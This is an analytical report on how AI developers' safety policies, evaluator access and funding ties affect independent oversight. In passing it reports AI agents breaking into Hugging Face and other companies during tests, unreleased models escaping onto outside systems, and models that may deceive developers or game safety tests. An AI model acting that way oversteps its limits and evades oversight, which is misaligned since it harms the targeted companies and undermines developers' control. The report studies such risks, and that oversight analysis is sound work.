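OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the April 2025 version, it might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI can adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall risk does not rise.

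In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that safety would depend increasingly on real-world safeguards as models became more capable. It promised stricter standards for deciding whether those safeguards were sufficient, and new reports on how well they worked. Experts disagreed about the updated framework, and several praised the company for publishing it voluntarily. The framework's weak point is the condition about overall risk, because OpenAI decides for itself whether that risk has risen, and it does so when a competitor has just launched a product and it wants to respond.

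Google DeepMind had made a similar change in February 2025. Its revised *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. The company reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone applies them. Anthropic's footnote already included a similar idea, so the three companies' promises depended partly on one another.

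Since then, the law has begun to require some practices that were voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires, and it can still change those practices at will.

### Testing, teams and resignations

A company's written safety policy may not reflect its conduct, since it can neglect a policy it has kept or behave well after loosening one. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's 2025 policy revision came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The shorter reviews may not have meant less testing, because OpenAI had moved towards automated tests, with deeper reviews where needed. But Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more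 safety problems later, which is a reason not to assume that OpenAI's faster reviews were harmless.

The clearest broken promise was OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research. In July 2023 the company created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did. The complaint about computing power is easier to check than most, because OpenAI promised a specific share and must know how much the team received.

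Developers have also run models internally without the protections they apply in public. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during a 2026 test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that when its Claude models hacked three companies during testing, they lacked the monitoring it uses on public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports both admissions and quotes Alan Chan of GovAI as saying that published safety tests may not represent how developers actually use their models. A safety commitment that focuses on public release would miss this kind of danger.

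*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models, and some thought that training should stop. People with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Their fear is a prediction, not a record of what executives have done, but it is still some evidence, because these employees can see test results that outsiders cannot, and most of them would probably gain financially if the models went on sale.

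### Pauses and a shelved model

Both companies have also held back even when it put them at a disadvantage. In August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, after another escape, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October.

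OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

Of these decisions, shelving Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI can resist commercial pressure. The training pauses followed security failures that the company could hardly have ignored, especially after its agents had broken into another business. Astra was nearly ready to sell, and OpenAI withheld it because of its own test results. But the delay was short, and OpenAI may also have feared that a badly behaved model would damage its reputation.

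One example of Anthropic's restraint is Claude Mythos, a model that Amodei says the company held back for four months (Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*). On 30 November 2026, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

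The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Pushes Back Training of Newest AI Model by Six Weeks* (2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, the six-week delay gives up roughly as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

The company's shares nevertheless rose by 15.9 per cent that day. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that Anthropic had faced growing criticism from AI safety researchers who were once its closest allies. A single day's trading cannot show why investors bought. But if they like restraint, Anthropic may not have had to choose between safety and money, so the delay is weaker evidence that it would put safety first. Amodei could not, however, have been sure in advance that investors would approve.

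OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's delay all came after the companies had loosened their written promises, so the text of a policy is a poor guide to whether the company will stop. These cases don't show that discretion works better than rules, because the models of 2026 were also far more dangerous than those of 2023.

### A game with two developers

A numerical example makes Anthropic's argument about collective action easier to judge. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have business worth 10 points, and each can keep a safeguard, which reduces its own total by 2, or drop it. Each developer that drops it adds a risk of accidents that reduces both developers' totals by 3. If only one drops it, that developer also takes 2 points of business from the other. The table gives A's points, then B's.

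| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps it** | 8, 8 | 3, 9 |
| **A drops it** | 9, 3 | 4, 4 |

If developer B keeps the safeguard, developer A gets 9 points by dropping it and 8 by keeping it. If B drops it, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. A therefore gains a point by dropping the safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and get 4 points each, although each would have got 8 if both had kept it. This can happen even if neither developer is greedy, dishonest or mistaken.

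Thompson remarks that acting alone puts a reformer at a disadvantage. In the game, a developer that keeps the safeguard by itself gets 3 points, the worst result in the table. It could instead support a rule that bound both developers. Both should want such a rule, because it would raise each from 4 points to 8. A fine of more than 1 point for dropping the safeguard would be enough to make both keep it, and so would customers or investors who rewarded keeping it by more than 1 point.

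A company caught in a collective action problem should press for an enforceable rule, even a strict one, whereas a company using the problem as an excuse will prefer to keep its freedom. Williams and Freund complained in March 2026 that Anthropic's efforts to get regulation lagged behind its own argument. Mowshowitz later found a draft bill that the company had circulated "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). In November, however, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for a law to block models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Sam Altman has praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for limits on AI development across the industry. Their companies' lobbying on actual bills will be better evidence of which kind of company each one is than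 either statement.

A collective action problem can also be corruption, as it is when firms pay bribes because their rivals do.

The game leaves out harm to the public. Suppose each dropped safeguard also takes 20 points from everyone else. A company that exists to benefit humanity should count that loss and therefore keep its safeguard whatever its rival does. Anthropic had an answer to this in a footnote to its old policy, which stated that if a rival had already dropped its safeguards, the extra risk from Anthropic doing the same "would be small".

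How much risk a developer adds by weakening its safeguards after others have done so depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little. Loss of control is different, because each careless developer creates a separate chance that a model escapes and causes a disaster. If that chance is 5 per cent for each of two developers, and the two are independent, the combined risk is 9.75 per cent. The second developer nearly doubles the danger, so "others are doing it anyway" is a bad reason to join them. Anthropic's rewrite of its safety commitments uses the same argument for both kinds of danger, although the argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control.

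### Four readings

People who agree on all these facts can still describe them in four ways.

| Reading | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Corruption | A need for money, customers or market position led the company to weaken the rule, and someone could have prevented it |
| Corrosion | The rule decayed in a way that nobody intended, foresaw or could have avoided |
| Justified revision | The rule was failing at its own purpose, and the new one serves that purpose better |
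| Noble cause corruption | People undermined a legitimate procedure because they believed it stood in the way of a good end |

The term "noble cause corruption" comes from police ethics. The standard example is an officer who is certain a suspect is guilty and therefore plants evidence on them. The officer gains nothing personally and may be right about the suspect, but planting evidence damages trials, which exist because police officers are sometimes wrong even when they are certain.

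Corrosion fits these cases worst, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all changed their policies deliberately and published their reasons. At most, it describes how Anthropic's thresholds became harder to test as models improved, which nobody intended, but the company still chose how to respond.

There is a substantial case that Anthropic's revision was justified. The company kept its existing safeguards and explained the change before it had to pause because of any model. It had also put the earlier, stricter level of safeguards in place without waiting for its rivals. The new policy adds obligations. For instance, if Anthropic relies on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, both its board and the trust that elects most of its directors must approve the report. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review. In October, the company met one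 of its new public goals, a better method of finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters, nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

Recruits also relied on Anthropic's reputation for caution, which counts against the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, writes that many of them joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. Anthropic therefore owes them a reason for weakening its safety commitments that serves the original purpose of those commitments. "We would fall behind" meets that standard only if staying in front makes AI safer.

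Noble cause corruption is the most serious risk here, because Anthropic's stated reason for staying in front is also its reason for existing. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, partly because recruits tell other employers why they turned them down. Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the method still works to some extent for a company that is behind. If Anthropic could lose its lead and keep some of its influence, a pause would harm safety less than the argument for dropping the promise implies. Amodei denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes that it is close to that, with the company racing to the most capable AI it can control and then pausing to use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects the lead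 to be less than a month, which would leave little time for that research, but also thinks that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices.

Sincerity does not settle whether this is corruption, since the police officer is sincere too. It would help to know what would change the company's mind. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he names no result that would lead it to believe this. The old thresholds were a flawed attempt to name such results in advance. A company that removes them and asks people to trust its judgment has weakened the procedure that protected it from being misled by its own good intentions. The November delay is evidence that this judgment sometimes favours caution, but it would be stronger evidence if the share price had fallen and the company had kept to its decision.

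The evidence for ordinary institutional corruption is weaker. Anthropic's huge computing bills make a pause expensive, but no published document shows that they led to the rewrite. The tendency test does not require such a document. Under both versions of the policy, the people who decide whether a model is too dangerous run a company that loses money if it is. The old policy made that conflict worse in one respect, because an honest answer could force an expensive pause. The new policy makes it easier to answer honestly and then continue anyway. The rewrite is therefore best described as a defensible revision that left the company more exposed to noble cause corruption.

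OpenAI's clause about rivals is harder to defend as a revision. The argument about misuse supports the clause, as it does Anthropic's footnote, and so does the condition that overall risk must not rise. But OpenAI explained less about why the old limit had failed, and the clause takes effect when commercial pressure is greatest. The shelving of Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI will not always use that freedom to release.

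OpenAI's promise to give its superalignment team a fifth of its computing power is the strongest candidate for institutional corruption. The company could have kept this promise without any rival's cooperation, and the promise did not depend on a threshold that proved impossible to measure. OpenAI needed the same chips for products and new models, and according to Leike, it put those uses ahead of the team's research. A record of who asked for computing power, who refused it and how the company used it instead would show whether his account is right.

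## Evaluators and researchers who depend on AI companies

A record of how OpenAI divided its computing power would be more convincing if an outsider had checked it. But outsiders who check AI companies often depend on the companies they check. An evaluator may need fees, a university researcher may need free computing power, and both need access to models that only the company can grant. They may also hope for a job at the company, need its permission to publish, or rely on donations from people who own its shares.

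A company's power over the evaluators and researchers who study it depends largely on whether it can withhold future benefits after seeing their results. Suppose an evaluator earns $100,000 from each assessment and the developer chooses whom to hire. If developers rehire lenient evaluators 90 per cent of the time and strict ones 40 per cent of the time, a strict report costs the evaluator $50,000 in expected income. The evaluator therefore has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks. The prospect of losing access creates the same incentive, because an evaluator without access has nothing to assess. A company has less power over a researcher whose grant it has already paid in full, though the researcher may want another.

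Most of these benefits are what Thompson calls institutional gains. Evaluators can't evaluate models without access, and those who work closely with a company's staff will usually understand its models better, so cutting every tie would make evaluations worse. A good remedy would keep the access but stop the company from choosing who gets it.

### Company ties in AI research

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots. About 28 per cent had at least one author who worked for a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36 per cent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It was highest at the most prestigious conferences.

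Bosten and Kleinberg count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest because it gives the author an interest that could interfere with their judgment. They stress that having a conflict does not mean the author acted on it. Their method misses university researchers who take a company's money or computing credits without working for it.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used acknowledgements to identify who funded 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funding. The difference may arise because companies fund better researchers or because their funding pays for larger experiments. Companies also release software and models that other researchers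 use and cite.

The study's results give little support to the "greater insularity" that its title also attributes to company-funded work. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than other papers cited them, but the corresponding gap was even larger for papers with other funding and for papers with none.

Neither study compared the papers' conclusions, so neither shows that company ties bias AI research. Cochrane's review of drug trials provides stronger evidence about bias because it compared results and conclusions by sponsor. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that a better test in their own field would be to follow researchers' work before and after they join a company.

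Such research needs honest disclosure, but disclosure is patchy. The main language-processing association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, and Bosten and Kleinberg propose adding a simple statement or checkbox to paper submissions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that the article did not disclose. The publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Disclosure would let readers discount an argument, but the author would still depend on the company.

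### Influence without persuasion

A company can change what a field concludes without changing any researcher's mind, by funding researchers whose methods or interests already suit it, without interfering in their work. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this industrial selection.

Company grants can change the balance of a field's published findings even when every paper is honest and competent. Suppose 100 researchers study whether chatbots make people lonely. Half run month-long experiments and find no harm, and half follow people for years and find some harm. Each researcher publishes one paper a year. If a company's grants let each researcher in the first group publish two, the share of papers that find no harm rises from a half to two-thirds. Later, the funded researchers' longer publication lists help them become editors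 and reviewers, who influence what others publish.

Access to data can have the same effect. When Meta worked with academics to study its platforms' influence on the 2020 US election, the experimental designs needed Meta's approval, and the academics invited to take part had worked with the company before. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the study, which reduced the harm the researchers could observe.

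The choice of statistical standard also matters. One of the election experiments estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent. If leaving had no effect, a result that large would occur by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised that probability to 7.6 per cent, above the usual limit of 5 per cent, so the researchers did not count the result as an effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers had used a limit of 10 per cent when looking for benefits to well-being. The correction was good practice, but it is a problem that the literature applies a stricter standard to harms than to benefits.

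These examples come from an argument, not a systematic survey, and most are about social media. But the same conditions exist at AI developers, which hold the only full records of what people say to their chatbots and decide which outsiders may study them.

### Influence on AI policy

Governments also rely on companies for information about AI. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They spoke with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked how companies were influencing US policy and whether this could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads to policy that harms the public interest.

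| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| Deference to industry's technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Some interviewees thought developers set the agenda partly by publishing their own safety commitments, such as Anthropic's scaling policy, which then become the starting point for regulation. One, a former congressional staffer, described what amounts to industrial selection in policy, saying that companies support people whose sincere beliefs already match their own "rather than paying them to change their view".

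The same staffer observed that technical experts in congressional offices, some of them industry-funded, make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be a sign of industry influence, or of experts recognising unworkable proposals. Wei and colleagues accept that regulators need industry's knowledge, and count influence as capture only if the resulting policy harms the public.

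By that standard, most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. Most of those who feared capture expected rules that were too weak, while only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. These numbers reflect which channels experts had in mind in 2024, when no general-purpose AI rules were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union, but do not measure how much any channel changed a policy.

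### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

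The evaluation group METR had already tried a broader approach. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access.

Anthropic's terms have improved since then. It had the right to veto or redact an earlier METR review, published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A veto right can still influence a report even if it is never used, because reviewers know about it while they write.

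EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and have access similar to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic has no veto under this new arrangement. It can remove sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, but it decides which information falls into those categories.

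OpenAI's programme began in November with four organisations. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor training. The rules for all four, set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include disclosure of conflicts of interest and periods in which OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

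| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six from Apollo Research for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks; also METR and Goodfire |
| What they see | Much of what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Material chosen for each assessment, such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring records |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information |
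| Veto or delay | No veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Ending access | Anthropic can withdraw it | The pilots end on schedule unless OpenAI agrees to continue |

The greatest difference is in how evaluators may talk to staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo Research can speak to freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee with a serious complaint may stay silent if Apollo has to tell OpenAI before they talk.

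Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which also give Apollo Research some protection. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the team can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

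Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of what Sam Altman promised. That seems right, because the programme consists of useful but narrow investigations, whereas Anthropic has let METR see something closer to what an employee sees.

METR has already disagreed publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could reveal whether it had done so and whether the missing material mattered. This is good evidence that METR can publish an unwelcome judgment, though a finding that threatened a major launch would be a harder test.

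METR depends less on the companies it evaluates for money than most auditors do. In 2025 it stated on its website that it had not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it had accepted free model access and computing credits. It relied on donations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The case for Goodfire's independence is weaker. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

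Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could end its access at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check, but METR's November review shows that this goes too far. METR can inform the public even if it cannot stop Anthropic, though only while Anthropic gives it access.

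### Gifts from Anthropic's staff

A rule against taking fees from an AI company may not cover gifts from the company's owners. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and AI safety is a natural cause for them and for the employees who also plan to donate.

Critics fear that money from Anthropic's own shares could end up funding much of its oversight. Some safety organisations evaluate Anthropic, while others campaign for laws that would restrict it. Employees who believe in Anthropic's strategy will tend to give more to groups that find the strategy sensible than to groups that want to stop the company. Even if no donor attaches a condition, the groups that can afford to hire and publish will, over time, be those whose work the company can tolerate, as in industrial selection.

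Gifts of shares create a second problem. Suppose a safety group has an annual budget of $10 million, of which $6 million comes from employees of an AI company who each give a fixed number of shares. If the share price fell by 40 per cent, the group would lose $2.4 million, nearly a quarter of its budget. The group would therefore have a financial reason not to publish a report that might alarm investors, and not to support a law that would reduce the company's profits.

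Defenders of the gifts can reply that people are entitled to fund what they believe in, and that Anthropic has thousands of employees who disagree about many things, including its safety policy. Some might fund its critics. Governments and older foundations also pay for AI safety work, and could dilute the influence of Anthropic's staff. Refusing the gifts could leave oversight with much less money, which would also suit a company that wanted to avoid oversight.

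These replies suggest that capture is avoidable, but it remains a risk. Disagreement among employees helps only if it leads them to fund different groups, and colleagues who share an employer, friends and financial advisers may well make similar choices. Researchers could track what proportion of safety funding comes from Anthropic stock, and whether groups that call for binding limits on developers grow more slowly than others. Slower growth would not by itself show capture, since some groups grow slowly because their work is poor.

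Donors can easily reduce the second problem by selling their shares first and paying for several years in advance, so that the group would lose nothing if the share price fell. The first problem is harder because it comes from who chooses the recipients. Donors could give to a common fund whose managers had no ties to Anthropic, but they would have to accept grants to people who want to shut the company down.

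### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of a remedy for dependent auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where many polluting plants had to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for some plants, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

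The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants, of which the researchers randomly chose 233 for the new system. The rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
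- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Firms that audited plants under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that their incentives, more than their honesty or skill, explained most of the false reports.

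More honest auditing also led the plants to pollute less. Emissions fell by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest improvement that came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The plants had a reason to respond because the regulator could act on the reports.

The experiment assigned plants at random, so its evidence is stronger than that of most studies of dependence. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how well any one of them would work alone. For example, paying auditors from a pool might achieve little if companies could still choose their auditor, and so might assigning auditors at random if nobody checked their work.

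### Changing the payer and hiding the payer

A simpler reform is for someone other than the developer to hire the evaluator, but the new payer may also have an interest in the result, as with investor-paid credit ratings. A government that bought AI for its army might prefer a lenient evaluation of its supplier, while a rival developer would prefer a harsh one. Paying evaluators from a pool with several contributors avoids dependence on any one of them, provided that none can choose the evaluator.

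Blinding instead keeps evaluators from knowing whose interests are at stake. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, telling some that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous, especially on the scale that required more personal judgment. Lawyers' habit of choosing sympathetic experts cannot explain this difference, because the researchers assigned each expert to a side.

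A company's reputation can also influence reviewers who have no connection to it. *Reviewer Bias in Single- Versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at WSDM, one of the ten conferences Gnewuch and Ruas studied. Each paper had two reviewers who could see who wrote it and two who could not. Knowing that a paper came from a leading company roughly doubled the odds that a reviewer would recommend accepting it. Part of the citation advantage of company-funded papers could therefore come from prestige, though the experiment measured reviewers' recommendations, not citations.

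Evaluators who work inside Anthropic know whose model they are testing, but they could still remove names from a sample of its outputs, mix them with outputs from other developers' models, and send them to a second group for scoring. Some scorers would recognise a model by its style, so the evaluators should ask them to guess the developer and check whether they guess better than chance.

### A common pool for AI evaluations

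A system like Gujarat's for AI developers would need seven steps:

1. **Collect the money.** Each developer pays into a fund according to a formula, such as its spending on training. The payment must not depend on what evaluators find. American national banks already pay for supervision in a similar way, through fees to a federal agency that chooses their examiners.
2. **List the qualified evaluators.** The fund's managers test their skills and exclude anyone from assessing a company in which they own shares, or where they recently worked or have applied for a job. They also have to decide how much money from a company's staff an evaluator can accept.
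3. **Draw the assignments at random.** The developer can object to an evaluator because of a proven conflict of interest or security risk, but someone else rules on the objection.
4. **Set the access in advance.** All evaluators get the same rights to see models, training records and staff, so none has to earn them by being agreeable. Apollo Research's proposals for employee-level access are a reasonable starting point.
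5. **Check the work.** A second team repeats a random part of each assessment. If it repeats a fifth of the tests, an evaluator who falsifies one has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, and one who falsifies ten has an 89 per cent chance.
6. **Publish the findings.** An independent reviewer decides which details are too sensitive and states whether their removal affects the conclusions.
7. **Send the results to someone who can act.** In Gujarat that was the regulator. Without such a body, a developer could pay its share, read an alarming report and carry on.

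The fifth step is the hardest to copy because AI has no instrument for measuring the most serious dangers. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney and learn which auditor was right. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the existing tests. A second evaluation might therefore not show whether the first was right, since two honest teams could disagree and two teams using the same poor test could make the same mistake.

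The fund could partly solve this by planting known faults in practice models and counting how many each team finds, though this would only measure skill at finding the kinds of faults someone thought to plant. Paying evaluators for agreeing with a second team would be riskier, because it would discourage them from reporting a danger that others had missed. Until the methods improve, bonuses should depend only on results that a second team can verify, such as whether a safeguard was switched on.

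A shortage of qualified people is the most immediate obstacle. Suppose there are 12 qualified teams, and five developers each need two at the same time. When the fund reaches the last developer, only four teams are free. If conflicts of interest exclude a third of those, the fund has to choose two from the two or three that remain. The most important protection is still in place, because the company does not choose its evaluator, but the company can predict who will come. The shortage would also put pressure on the fund's managers to relax the conflict rules. If they did, they could assign people who hoped to work for the developer they were assessing.

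Higher pay and longer contracts would attract more evaluators, though developers can outbid almost anyone for the same people. Making evaluators wait before joining a company they had assessed would protect their independence but make the job less attractive. Assessing fewer models thoroughly might be better than assessing every model with a weak team.

Companies could also influence whoever runs the pool. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. The proposal may be useful, because Anthropic knows more about the practical problems than most governments do. But it would also be agenda-setting of the kind Wei and colleagues' interviewees described, so officials should compare it with proposals from people who have no stake in the result.

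Developers could try part of this system before any law required them to admit evaluators. For each model, a developer could choose one team, let an independent organisation draw a second by lot, and give both the same access. If the teams picked by developers were consistently more favourable across, say, 20 models, the case for a pool would be much stronger. If the two teams' reports matched, companies' choice of evaluator would matter less than critics fear, although both teams might still be too lenient if they hoped for jobs at those developers.

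## Remedies inside companies and in law

A common pool for AI evaluations would stop developers from choosing their evaluators but would still pay the evaluators. Thompson thinks any reform of institutional corruption must also leave institutions a way to get what they need, because an institution that loses a gain it needs has to get it from somewhere else. His example is that doctors who own diagnostic centres may serve their communities by doing so, but their profits should not depend on referring their own patients. News organisations need access to powerful people and can get it without giving up their independence.

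AI developers need money, computing power and skilled staff. Reformers can change who supplies these resources, or keep the same suppliers and limit their influence over the developers' decisions.

### Changing the source of income

A developer can avoid depending on advertisers by charging its users. Its income then depends more on the people it says its chatbot serves, but it still has a reason to encourage return visits, because people cancel subscriptions they do not use.

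A flat subscription fee discourages a developer from padding usage only while models are expensive to run. Suppose a subscriber who pays $20 a month starts having 100 extra conversations a month out of habit, and each costs the developer 5 cents, or $60 a year in total. If the habit makes her 10 percentage points more likely to renew for another year, it brings in an expected $24, so the developer would earn more if she used the chatbot less. If each conversation costs 1 cent instead, the extra ones cost only $12 a year and the developer profits from the habit.

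Research on journalism supports limits on advertising. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz, 2006) compared the mutual funds that publications recommended with those that had advertised in them. After adjusting for the funds' other characteristics, it found that three personal finance publications favoured their advertisers but two national newspapers did not. Readers lost little, because the favoured funds performed about as well as the ones they displaced. The comparison is correlational, but it fits the idea that a publication resists advertisers more easily when it depends less on each one.

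OpenAI's rule that advertisements do not influence answers costs it little while advertising is a small share of its revenue. A published cap on that share of, say, 10 per cent would keep the cost low. But advertising pays for serving people who cannot afford a subscription, so a cap would also limit how many of them OpenAI could serve.

Public money could remove the need for customers, but governments have offered far too little of it to build the most advanced models. In 2023 the task force that designed the National AI Research Resource, a shared computing service for American researchers, proposed $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for future models in the first half of 2026, an annual rate about 45 times as high. Swiss universities released a model called Apertus in 2025, trained on a public supercomputer, but it was well behind the best commercial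 models. A developer funded by public money would depend on the government, which could be a problem if the government wanted fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did.

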